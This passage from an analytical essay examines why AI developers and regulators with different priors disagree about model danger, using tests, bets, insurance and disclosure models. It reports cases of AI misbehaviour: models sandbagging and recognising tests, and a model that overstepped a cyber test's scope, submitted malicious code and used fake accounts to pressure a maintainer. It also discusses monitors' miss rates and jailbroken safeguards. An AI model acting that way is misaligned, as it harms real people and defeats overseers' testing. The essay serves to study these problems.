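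As in the work of Acemoglu and colleagues, the two sides come to predict the same test results while disagreeing about the danger. But in that work's theorem, each side is almost sure that it will learn the truth from the tests, and a large disagreement can remain even as doubts about the tests approach zero. In this example, both sides know from the start that a clean record cannot rule out danger, and the gap between them depends on how large their doubts are. If both values of q shrank towards zero, so would both final probabilities. The example also doesn't depend on the tails of anyone's beliefs.

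### Estimating q by monitoring

To agree about q, a developer and a regulator need evidence other than a record of clean tests. They can look for signs of bad intentions in how a model works as well as in its final actions. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the usual method, in which a second AI model reads an agent's actions and the reasoning text the agent uses to plan them. If dangerous models tend to reveal bad intentions in that text, q is low for any test that uses such a monitor.

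*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. UK AISI has tracked these properties in its tests of models before release, and some are weakening faster than it expected when it warned about the problem in May. Its *Technical primer* (2026) adds that the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques are "poorly understood". These findings suggest that q is rising, but they do not give it a value, so a developer at 1% and a regulator at 30% could both accept them.

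To measure how often a monitor misses something, researchers need cases where they already know the answer. In July 2026 UK AISI checked its cheating monitor against examples that people had identified by hand. It still treated the monitor's count of cheating attempts as a lower bound. The estimated miss rate may also be too low for hidden misbehaviour, because it was calculated only from examples that people could spot.

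Researchers can also train models to sandbag, which means to deliberately underperform on a test, and then count how often the sandbagging goes undetected. In December 2025 UK AISI published an auditing game that evaluated ten detection methods. In a game of this kind, one team prepares models that sandbag and another tries to identify them. The resulting miss rate may not apply to models that learned to sandbag on their own, which might be easier or harder to catch.

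### Models that recognise a test

A model that would misbehave after release can pass every test if it recognises when it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien cites work by OpenAI, Apollo Research and Anthropic showing that frontier models can already tell tests from real use with high reliability, and that some reason about how to respond strategically.

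Anthropic used tools that read Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity to examine transcripts of automated behavioural tests, and scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made. The LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of the transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

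Cheema objects that Anthropic offered little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, the 43% is weak evidence about q. A model that notices a test may behave better than usual because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it thinks nothing real is at stake.

Mythos 5 seems to have reacted in the second way during a UK AISI test in July 2026. The task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went outside the scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure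 the maintainer to accept it. The attempt did no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the test in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

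They recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation. If a safe model would also attack people it believed to be simulated, the attack is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. If the belief was only an excuse, as the model's invalid grounds for it and its own answers suggest, the ratio is much higher.

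Anthropic and UK AISI agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) lists improved training and awareness of being tested as the competing explanations. This comes close to a real dispute about q between a developer and a public body. Both explanations predict good behaviour under test, so seeing the newer models behave well again on the same tests would give neither side much reason to change its mind.

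Researchers could learn more by changing what the model believes about its situation. If they made it less suspicious that it was being tested and it still behaved well, improved training would become the more likely explanation for its good behavior. This method works only if researchers can tell what the model believes, so it faces the same difficulty as monitoring the model.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, relies on more than clean test results to argue that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. Its assessment of the models' alignment is one of four arguments. The others draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, and how the company trained the current models. The report also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may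 be more prevalent than Anthropic believes.

This is a sensible way to argue if q is hard to measure. Clean tests can at best multiply the odds of danger by q, so a developer that wants a lower figure needs other reasons to think that the prior or q is low. Outsiders may find those reasons hard to check. For example, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of the evaluation group METR, reviewed the misalignment section using only Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could assess its reasoning but not test the models.

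### Tests in which success is visible

Cyber tests avoid this problem when a model succeeds, because a model cannot fake breaking into a network. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into UK AISI's hardest network in every run, which a model without the necessary skills would almost never do. The likelihood ratio is therefore enormous, and nobody needs to estimate q. Even parties with very different priors should agree about what the model can do.

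When a model fails a cyber test, the result is harder to interpret than a pass, because a capable model might be sandbagging. The two sides should therefore agree more easily that a model has a dangerous capability than that it lacks one.

Tests of safeguards have a similar asymmetry. Everyone can see a successful jailbreak, but even if thousands of hours of testing turn up no universal jailbreak, a better attacker might still find one. In the Fable 5 dispute, that chance played the same role as q. Someone who thought weak safeguards would often survive such testing had little reason to be reassured by the result.

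In the disputes of 2026, the two sides agreed more readily about capabilities than about safeguards or intentions. We would expect this if different priors about hidden behaviour caused the disputes, but the stakes view can also explain it, since only the dispute over safeguards took a product off the market.

### How far people who disagree about AI risk have moved

The best evidence on whether real people converge comes from forecasters and AI experts, not developers and regulators. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover.

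*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, published by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues in 2024, reports a study of 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI risk. The sceptics were two experts and nine superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-range forecasts. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field. For eight weeks, both groups read background material, debated online and held moderated video calls in pairs.

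| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm from AI within a thousand years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

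The concerned group's median implied odds 333 times the sceptics' at the start and 208 times at the end. The debate persuaded people less than this modest convergence suggests, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited how policymakers and the public had responded to AI.

The disagreement does not seem to come from misunderstanding, since each group could summarise the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other group did. The two groups also expected similar technology by 2100. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that killing everyone is hard. The concerned group reasoned from what happened to less intelligent species after more intelligent ones arrived. These starting points look a lot like different priors, although Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much of the gap comes from worldviews or motives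 unrelated to evidence.

The study mostly tested whether argument brings people together, whereas the merging of opinions depends on new data. But it also asked participants how future evidence would affect their views. One of the best questions they found was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could replicate on their own, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

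The sceptics' answers help to explain why the expected effect was so small. Their median probability that an evaluator would report such a finding was 1%, and the finding would have raised their median probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, still far below the concerned group's. That increase corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 10, which makes the finding stronger evidence than the flag in the earlier examples.

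Rosenberg and colleagues also suspected that people's expectations affect how they interpret an event. If an AI resisted being shut down, someone who expected AI to be dangerous might picture it defying a powerful government, while a sceptic might assume the event met the definition only on a technicality. Acemoglu and colleagues model this kind of uncertainty about what a signal means.

The study was small, and the institute chose the participants because they disagreed. The question was also about a date more than 75 years away, so a few years of evidence may not help much in answering it. A developer and a regulator arguing about what one model will do in the next six months would get an answer much sooner.

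More recent work finds wide disagreement among experts on other AI questions too. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attributed roughly half of the variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. The experts did not all have the same information, so this split does not measure how much their priors differed.

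In the 2023 study, the most informative question for each group was whether people like its own members would change their minds. The sceptics would have learned most if superforecasters had changed their view, and the concerned group if alignment researchers had. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people expect a trusted peer to change their mind only in response to surprising new information. If developers and regulators think the same way, a warning from another developer may change a company's view more than the same warning from a government.

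## Whether the two sides would bet on their beliefs

If two people give different probabilities for the same event, there is a price at which both expect to profit from betting on it. Anyone can publish a low estimate of danger, but a party that bets on its estimate loses money if the estimate is wrong.

Suppose a developer and a regulator have seen the same flag, and each estimates the probability that an attacker will use a model to break into a hospital's network within six months of its release. A panel they both trust would confirm the incident. The developer's estimate is 14% and the regulator's is 66.7%. The developer sells the regulator a contract for 40 that pays 100 if the incident happens. The developer expects to pay out 14 on average, so its expected gain is 26. The regulator values the contract at 66.7, so its expected gain is 26.7. At any price between 14 and 66.7, both would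 expect to gain.

A difference in stakes would not produce this trade. If both sides believed 14% but had decision thresholds of 20% and 5%, they would still disagree about the release, but the regulator would not pay 40 for a contract it valued at 14.

### Why private information does not lead to a bet

Private information seems to create the same opportunity. In the earlier example with a common prior, the developer's probability was 47.1% after its private flag, and the regulator's was 2.4% after its clean result. If the developer offered to buy the contract at 20, both would at first expect to profit.

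The trade falls through once each side asks why the other wants it. The developer's offer reveals its flag, and the regulator's willingness to sell at 20 reveals its clean result. Both therefore revise their estimates to 16.5%, as they did when they exchanged probabilities, and the developer withdraws the offer.

*Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982) proves that this happens in general. It assumes the traders do not enjoy risk and have already made every trade that benefits them all. Each trader then receives private information. If it is common knowledge that everyone is willing to make a further trade, everyone must be indifferent to it, and traders who dislike risk will not trade at all. The economist Milton Harris called this the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's remark that he would never join a club that would have him as a member.

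The theorem requires only that the traders' beliefs are concordant, meaning that they interpret the evidence in the same way. Their priors about the danger can differ. Traders with different priors will bet before any evidence arrives, and stop when the risk of a larger bet outweighs the expected profit. Suppose that at this point both would accept a small extra bet at odds of 1 to 9. If both then see a flag and agree that its likelihood ratio is 8, both move to odds of 8 to 9 and have no reason to bet again. But if the developer thinks the ratio is only 2, it moves to 2 to 9, and the two sides will want to increase their bet.

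The timing of bets could therefore show where two priors differ. If Anthropic and US officials had been able to bet on Fable 5, a burst of betting at its release would have suggested that they started with different estimates of the danger. A second burst after both had read Amazon's report would have suggested that they disagreed about what a narrow jailbreak shows.

### When a bet must exist

The converse result is more useful for identifying different priors. In a model with finitely many states, the parties lack a common prior exactly when there is a bet that every party expects to profit from in every state. The bet's appeal to all of them is then common knowledge. In *Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets*, Samet (1998) gives a short geometric proof, credits Morris and Feinberg with proving the result independently, and notes that for two parties it also follows from work by Bonanno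 and Nehring.

Many different priors could lead to the same beliefs that a party would hold after each thing it might learn. The possible priors are the weighted averages of those beliefs, where each weight is the probability of learning the corresponding thing. If each probability distribution is a point in space, these averages form a convex set, which means the set contains the straight line between any two of its points. A common prior is a point in both parties' sets.

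If the two sets of priors do not overlap, a flat surface fits between them. Its equation assigns a number to each state, and these numbers can be chosen so that their average is positive under every prior in the developer's set and negative under every prior in the regulator's. If the regulator pays the developer these amounts, then whatever each has learned, both expect to gain. If the sets share a prior, no such payments exist, because their average under that prior would have to be both positive and negative. Samet extends the argument to any number of parties.

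The earlier example of four beliefs that fit no common prior illustrates such a bet. After a flag, each side sees a 43% chance that the other has one too. After a clean result, the developer puts the chance that the other side has a flag at 12%, and the regulator puts it at 15%. Given these beliefs, the following payments appeal to both sides.

| Developer's result | Regulator's result | Payment |
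|---|---|---|
| Flag | Flag | Regulator pays 57 |
| Flag | Clean | Developer pays 42 |
| Clean | Flag | Developer pays 44 |
| Clean | Clean | Regulator pays 7 |

Both sides expect to gain 0.57 after a flag. After a clean result, the developer expects to gain 0.88 and the regulator 0.35. Each would accept the bet whatever it had seen, so neither has to worry about why the other accepts. If the regulator's 15% were 12%, a common prior would exist, and the regulator would expect to lose 1.12 after a clean result. By Samet's theorem, no other set of payments would then let both sides expect to gain whatever they had seen.

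These payments depend only on test results, so the parties could settle the bet without waiting for anyone to be harmed. The developer with a 2% prior and the regulator with a 20% prior could make a simpler bet of this kind on whether their first test produces a flag, which they consider 11.4% and 24% likely, respectively. If the developer sold the regulator a contract for 17 that paid 100 for a flag, the developer would expect to gain 5.6 and the regulator 7. But this bet would not help them settle a disagreement about dangerous models that pass every test.

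### What an accepted or refused bet would show

An accepted bet is weaker evidence of different priors than the theorem suggests, because real parties may not reason as carefully as the theorem assumes. In an example from Milgrom and Stokey, two traders with a common prior each think they have a 2/3 chance of winning a one-dollar bet. Each checks that the other would have accepted in every situation that seems possible, concludes that the acceptance reveals nothing, and takes the bet. If they carried the reasoning further, they would find that both should accept only in the one situation where the chances are even. It would be better evidence of different priors if a developer and a regulator still wanted to bet after several rounds of hearing each other accept. Lipman's result on finite rounds of questions implies that even this would not rule out a common prior completely.

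A party may also gain or lose from the incident itself, which again makes it hard to separate beliefs from stakes. A developer faces lawsuits and lost customers if attackers use its model, and selling the contract would add to that loss. So a developer that sells at 40 is probably confident that an incident is unlikely. A regulator that buys at 40 may only want money for repairs after an attack. Even if it shared the developer's 14% estimate, it would buy if money were worth a little over four times as much to it after an incident.

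Regulators are unlikely to make such bets. American agencies may spend public money only for purposes Congress has approved, and an agency that held the contract would profit from the kind of incident it is supposed to prevent.

A refusal to bet is harder to interpret than an acceptance. Either side may refuse because it suspects that the other has private information, such as the regulator's classified intelligence or the developer's unpublished test results. Some parties also have a range of probabilities in mind instead of one number. If the developer thinks the chance is between 5% and 45%, and the regulator thinks it is between 35% and 80%, a cautious developer will not sell below 45 and a cautious regulator will not buy above 35, so they would never bet even though they disagree.

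The worst outcomes create another problem, because someone who placed an ordinary bet on human extinction could never collect. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Smaller catastrophes have a similar problem, because the loser might be unable to pay. Hurricane Katrina caused about $125 billion in damage, and Lawfare points out that an AI company's liability is in effect limited to what it can pay. If a disaster would bankrupt a developer anyway, the developer could sell contracts on it with little concern for the payout.

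One solution is for the sceptic to pay first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030. This amounts to a 13-year loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, which Yudkowsky need not repay if the world ends, so the probability of doom that would justify accepting it depends on the borrower's other options. Someone who could otherwise borrow at 2% above inflation should accept only if they think that probability is above 35%, while someone who would have had to pay 5.5% anyway should accept if they think there is any chance at all. The two men's public arguments are therefore better evidence of their beliefs than the terms of the bet.

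### Liability insurance

Insurance for AI developers resembles the worked bet, except that the developer is the buyer. A developer may want insurance even if it agrees with the insurer about the risk, because it would rather pay a small certain sum than risk a ruinous loss. Milgrom and Stokey exclude this motive by assuming that the traders have already made every trade they wanted for this reason. The sale of a policy is therefore not evidence that the two have different priors.

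The price of insurance would be more informative. An insurer that charges $15 million for a policy that pays $500 million after an incident presumably thinks the incident is less than 3% likely. How much less depends on the insurer's costs and how much it charges for bearing the risk.

Developers have had trouble buying enough insurance. EconoFact cites a 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI could not get as much cover for emerging AI risks as it might need for lawsuits, and adds that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead. *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions* (Jeziorski, 2026) describes insurers rapidly adding sweeping AI exclusions when companies that use AI renew their cyber, professional and general liability policies. Verisk, which writes the standard wording for most US commercial insurers, has published forms that let them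 exclude generative AI from general liability cover, according to *The coverage gap*.

Insurers have money at stake and no product to defend, but their retreat does not necessarily support the regulators' view of the danger, because they could retreat even if they thought an incident unlikely. *The coverage gap* quotes Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. They cannot price the risk of a fault in a widely used model that leads to thousands of claims at once.

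Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim this year. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects to pay $10 million and will pay more than $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. If all the companies rely on one model, and its failure would make them all file claims, the insurer still expects to pay $10 million but has a 1% chance of owing $1 billion. Each company's chance of a claim is the same in both cases, but an insurer with $100 million in reserves could cover only the first group.

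Insurers also lack past losses to learn from, which AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* calls the core challenge. They have the same reason as Milgrom and Stokey's traders to be wary of a willing counterparty, since a developer eager to insure a model may know something bad about it.

Some insurers sell AI cover. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* lists performance warranties from Munich Re and policies from the newer firms Armilla and Testudo. Armilla requires continuing assessments of a model's quality, so customers have less of an information advantage over it. Insurers are therefore willing to price some ordinary AI failures, but these products are little evidence of how likely they think a catastrophe is.

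In the prospectus for its share offering, which became public on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned investors that no single insurer, and potentially not even the whole industry, may have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that the company thinks insurers may also lack the expertise. The warning is about the size of the loss and includes no probability. Companies also have a legal reason to list every serious risk in a prospectus, since investors may sue over one they weren't told about.

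The prospectus contains one commitment that looks more like the seller's side of a bet. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic has agreed to some uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without limit. It also reports that the company's insurance did not fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, so Anthropic knows it may have to cover such losses itself. But *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) describes the indemnities that AI providers offer as narrow, because providers will not accept open-ended liability for everything their customers do with a model. Uncapped indemnities for a few kinds of claim therefore show confidence only about those claims.

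### Catastrophe bonds and deposits

Catastrophe bonds could produce a public price for the more extreme risks. Investors in these bonds receive a high yield but lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster happens. Daniel Reti's *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, published by AI Frontiers in January 2026, proposes that frontier developers sponsor such bonds. AI Frontiers says Reti's company, Exona Lab, specialises in measuring AI risk, so it could benefit from such a market.

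Suppose a one-year bond pays 9% more than a safe investment, but investors lose everything if the incident happens. They would break even if the incident's probability were about 8%, so those who buy presumably think it is less likely than that. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) mentions a suggestion that bond prices could combine investors' private information about extreme AI risks. It also notes that these bonds are expensive because investors must provide the full amount in advance. Advance funding ensures that the money is there to pay, but the expense makes the yield a less exact guide to beliefs.

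No market in these bonds had formed by May 2026. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* attributes this to the lack of an accepted trigger, the measurable event that would cause investors to lose their money. A service outage or a model's withdrawal is easy to observe but may have little to do with people's losses. The developer and the regulator in the worked bet avoided this problem only because they had agreed on an incident and a panel. In June 2026, Anthropic and US officials had not even agreed on a scale for jailbreak severity.

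In *AI Risk Bonds*, Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini (2026) propose a version for present-day AI whose yield would change with a system's expected impact and how predictably it behaves. Developers of riskier systems would pay more to raise money. The yield would provide a running estimate of the risk, but that estimate would come from investors, who are not a party to the dispute. The developer is again buying protection, which it might want no matter how safe it thought its model was.

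A safety deposit would put the developer in the position of the seller in the worked bet. Suppose a company must deposit 100 before releasing a model and forfeits it if a defined incident happens. If the release is worth 40 to the company whether or not the incident happens, and the company has nothing else to lose, it should release the model only if it thinks the incident is less than 40% likely. With a deposit of 400, that threshold falls to 10%. If a regulator knew what the release was worth to the company, it could infer an upper limit on the company's probability from a decision to release, without betting any money itself.

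Developers would also have their own money at risk in a mutual insurer, which its customers own. Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026) argue in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* that frontier companies should form one, which would enforce standards and have members review one another's incidents. Each company would share the cost of its rivals' failures. If one company insisted that a rival pay twice as much as it did to cover a similar model, that would be better evidence that it thought the rival reckless than any remark to a reporter.

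For risks on which nobody could collect a payout, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) suggests that the government act as insurer and charge developers a mandatory fee based on the risk. The government would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including the developers themselves, and reward honest answers using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Under this method, respondents give their own answer and predict how others will answer, and they score well if their answer is more common than the group predicted. The government can therefore score answers without waiting for a catastrophe to show who was right. But the standard proof that the method rewards honesty assumes that respondents share a prior, so it is least reliable when developers and other experts disagree because their priors differ.

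## How different priors change what each side does

Different priors should affect which tests developers and regulators ask for, what they disclose and how long they negotiate, even though the two sides are unlikely to bet against each other. Economists and political scientists have worked out these effects for advisers, litigants and nations at war, so applying their results to AI takes some extrapolation.

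### Why both sides may want the same test

No one can expect a test to move their own probability in a particular direction. If a developer expected to be more confident after a test, it should be more confident already. But the developer can expect the test to move someone else's probability in a particular direction.

Suppose the developer's prior probability that a model is dangerous is 2%, the regulator's is 20%, and a test flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. A flag would raise the regulator's probability to 66.7%, and a clean result would lower it to 5.3%. The regulator's posterior would therefore average 54.4% if the model is dangerous and 11.4% if it is safe. The regulator gives these two cases weights of 20% and 80%, so it expects its own posterior to average 20%, the same as its prior. The developer gives them weights of 2% and 98%, so it expects the regulator's posterior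 to average 12.3%. By the same reasoning, the regulator expects the developer's probability to rise from 2% to 3.7% on average.

| Evidence | Where the developer expects the regulator to end up | Where the regulator expects the developer to end up |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 20% | 2% |
| One run of the test | 12.3% | 3.7% |
| Two independent runs | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| A perfect test | 2% | 20% |

Each side expects evidence to move the other toward its own view, and expects a better test to move the other further. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2021) proved a general version of this in *Information Validates the Prior*. They call one test more informative than another if adding random errors to the first test's results could reproduce the second's. Under certain ordering requirements, which always hold when a model can only be dangerous or safe, each party expects the more informative test to bring the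 other's average estimate closer to its own prior. A developer and a regulator may therefore both welcome a test for opposite reasons.

This result depends on the two sides agreeing about the test's accuracy. Suppose the developer thinks the test also flags 40% of safe models, while the regulator still believes the figure is 10%. The developer now sees a 40.8% chance of a flag, and knows that the regulator would treat one as strong evidence of danger. It therefore expects the test to raise the regulator's probability that the model is dangerous from 20% to 30.3% on average. The developer would then oppose the test even though it is 98% sure the model is safe.

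If developers and regulators have different priors about danger, we would expect developers to volunteer for tests they trust and resist those they think raise false alarms. Events in 2026 loosely fit this prediction. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI volunteered for CAISI's tests in May. Anthropic welcomed outside attacks on Fable 5's safeguards but rejected what officials inferred from one narrow jailbreak. In September, Anthropic also declined to give UK AISI a new model. This is harder to explain by different priors, because nothing suggests that Anthropic distrusted the institute's tests.

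Private information can also make a developer eager to test. If both sides start at 10% and the developer privately sees a clean result, it expects a further public test to lower the regulator's probability to 7.6%. But the regulator should then lower its probability a little when the developer offers the test, before seeing any result. If the developer is merely known to be an optimist, the regulator learns nothing from the offer.

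The May agreements help separate these explanations because they cover future models. A company that signs before a model exists cannot be acting on private test results about that model, so the agreements count against one kind of private information. They don't show that priors differ, because the company may be confident in general but may also want the government's goodwill.

### Why a developer that disagrees gathers more evidence and hides more of it

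Regulators get much of their evidence from the companies they oversee. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) models a decision maker who relies on an adviser with the same goals but a different prior. The adviser can work to obtain a result and may then disclose or hide it, but cannot falsify it.

In a hypothetical example, a regulator chooses how strictly to restrict a model, and both the regulator and the developer want the strictness to match the model's true danger score. Each side's loss is the square of the mismatch. The regulator expects a score of 50 and the developer expects 30, both with a standard deviation of 20. A test gives the true score plus an error, also with a standard deviation of 20, so each side's new estimate is halfway between its prior estimate and the test result.

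Without a test, the regulator sets the strictness at 50. The developer's expected loss is then 800, with 400 from its own uncertainty about the score and 400 (20²) because it thinks the regulator is 20 points too strict. If both see a test result, the expected loss falls by 500 to 300, with 200 from uncertainty and 100 (10²) from the remaining gap of 10 points. If the developer shared the regulator's prior, the result would reduce its expected loss by only 200.

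The next table adds developers whose interests favour restrictions 10 points looser than the true score warrants.

| Developer | Expected loss without a test | Expected loss with a public result | Gain from the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the regulator's prior and goals | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| Shares the prior, wants looser rules | 500 | 300 | 200 |
| Expects a score 20 points lower, shares the goals | 800 | 300 | 500 |
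| Expects a score 20 points lower, wants looser rules | 1,300 | 600 | 700 |
| Expects a score 20 points higher, wants looser rules | 500 | 200 | 300 |

Having different interests from the regulator does not by itself increase a developer's gain from investigating, because a developer that shares the regulator's prior has no reason to expect the result to favour it. Having a different prior increases the gain a great deal, and increases it most when the developer's interests favour the same policy as its prior. Che and Kartik call an adviser whose prior and interests align in this way a zealot. A developer that is worried about risk but has a commercial interest in loose rules has much less reason to investigate.

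If only the developer sees the result, it won't disclose everything. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer has a result to disclose. In equilibrium, the developer hides readings between about 56 and 96. It publishes lower readings because they lead to looser restrictions than silence would. It also publishes readings above 96, because at that level even the developer is alarmed enough to want the regulator to act. Knowing this, the regulator responds to silence by setting strictness at 52.9 instead of 50. Che and Kartik call this response "prejudice", and it gives the developer another reason to obtain results it can show.

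A regulator that could choose its adviser would therefore do better with someone who disagrees slightly than with someone who agrees completely. The regulator would lose little from any results the adviser hides, and the adviser would investigate noticeably more. If the regulator instead let the developer decide, the developer would have nobody to persuade and would investigate less.

*Team Disagreement and Productive Persuasion* (Bonomi, 2025) finds a related effect among colleagues who use a single technology. People work harder early on when their coworkers are more pessimistic about it. A developer may likewise take more care over a first release if officials doubt that the model is safe, because a smooth release would help change their minds.

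Different priors should therefore lead a developer to investigate harder after officials disagree with it, and to publish selectively. Anthropic did investigate harder after the June directive, testing eight other models on the exploit, but it was also trying to get its products back on sale. The table shows that stakes alone give no extra reason to investigate, but this result depends on the regulator adjusting its restrictions gradually. A company whose model is already completely banned has little to lose from another test, whatever it believes.

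Anthropic would also have had reason to expect vindication if it had private information about the safeguards. Selective disclosure is no better evidence of different priors, since Che and Kartik show that for any difference in priors, some difference in preferences would make an adviser hide exactly the same results. The risk tiers missing from OpenAI's reports could therefore reflect different priors or different preferences.

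### Choosing what a test can reveal

Developers often design the tests they run. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*, study a sender who has no private information but decides what a public test can reveal to a receiver with a different prior. Both understand the test and agree on how likely each result would be under each possible state of the world.

In one example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a project whose benefit is 1, 1.5 or 2. The politician gives these values probabilities of 85%, 10% and 5%, and the bureaucrat gives them 10%, 40% and 50%. The bureaucrat works in proportion to the expected benefit, which he puts at 1.7 and the politician puts at 1.1. A test that revealed the exact benefit seems bad for the politician, who would expect it to lower the bureaucrat's estimate to 1.1 on average.

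But a test that reveals only whether the benefit is 1.5 would help the politician. If the benefit is not 1.5, as she is 90% sure, the bureaucrat would raise his estimate to 1.83. If it is 1.5, he would lower it to 1.5. She therefore expects his estimate to average 1.8 after the test, and expects him to work harder than before. The test helps her because she thinks the result that encourages the bureaucrat is more likely than he thinks it is.

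An AI developer could use the same method to hide how bad a danger is. Suppose a model's danger is scored 0 for none, 1 for minor and 2 for severe, and the regulator sets the strictness of its restrictions equal to the score it expects.

| Danger | Developer's prior | Regulator's prior |
|---|---|---|
| None (0) | 90% | 50% |
| Minor (1) | 2% | 40% |
| Severe (2) | 8% | 10% |
| Expected score | 0.18 | 0.60 |

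The developer thinks the model is probably harmless, but that any danger would probably be severe. It expects a fully revealing test to lower the regulator's expected score to 0.18 on average. The developer can do better with a test that shows only whether there is any danger. A positive result would raise the regulator's expected score to 1.2, because the regulator would assume that the danger was probably minor. The developer gives this result a 10% chance, so it expects the regulator's score to average 0.12. If both had the regulator's prior, every test would leave the expected score at 0.60 on average, and the developer would have no reason to prefer one test over another.

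Alonso and Câmara prove that for almost every pair of priors, some test benefits the sender, provided there are at least three possible states, the receiver bases its action on an average over those states, and the sender cares about that action. This holds even when the sender already likes what the receiver believes.

The prediction is that developers will prefer coarse results where they privately think the details would look worse than the regulator expects, and detailed results where they think the details would look better. Developers certainly have the opportunity to choose the level of detail, since they run most of the evaluations of their own models. Testing this prediction would require both sides' priors for each level of harm, which neither has published.

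Coarse tests can also appeal to a developer that shares the regulator's prior, if the regulator makes an all-or-nothing decision. Suppose both think a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and the regulator will permit a release if that chance is at most 5%. With a perfect test, the chance of release is 80%. With a test that passes every safe model and 21% of dangerous ones, a pass would lower the regulator's estimate of the danger to just under 5%, so it would permit the release. The chance of release would then be 84.2%.

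A developer with a 2% prior gains much less by weakening the test. It expects a 98% chance of passing a perfect test and a 98.4% chance of passing the lenient one. A company that really is optimistic should therefore have little objection to a government institute designing a strict pass-or-fail test. OpenAI's cooperation with UK AISI on its hardest cyber range is not a good example of this, because OpenAI had already given GPT-6 Astra the highest cyber rating and so had no reassuring result to lose.

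The timing of the choice could help to rule out private information. A company that fixes a coarse test's categories before testing begins can't be hiding results, because there are none yet, but one that designs the test after seeing preliminary results may be hiding something it has learned.

### Waiting for evidence to persuade the other side

When each side expects future evidence to favour it, compromise can seem premature. Suppose a developer and a government are negotiating the terms on which a model may return to the market, and both expect the result of a new test soon. The developer would get 90% of what is at stake if the test finds no problem, and the government would get 90% if the test flags one.

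The developer, with its 2% prior, puts the probability of a flag at 11.4%, so it expects to get 80.9% of the total by waiting. The government, with its 20% prior, puts that probability at 24% and expects to get 29.2%. Their expected shares add up to 110%, more than any settlement today can give them, so they will wait as long as waiting reduces the total by less than about 9%. If they had a common prior and no private information, their expected shares would add up to 100%, and they would settle at once to avoid the loss from waiting.

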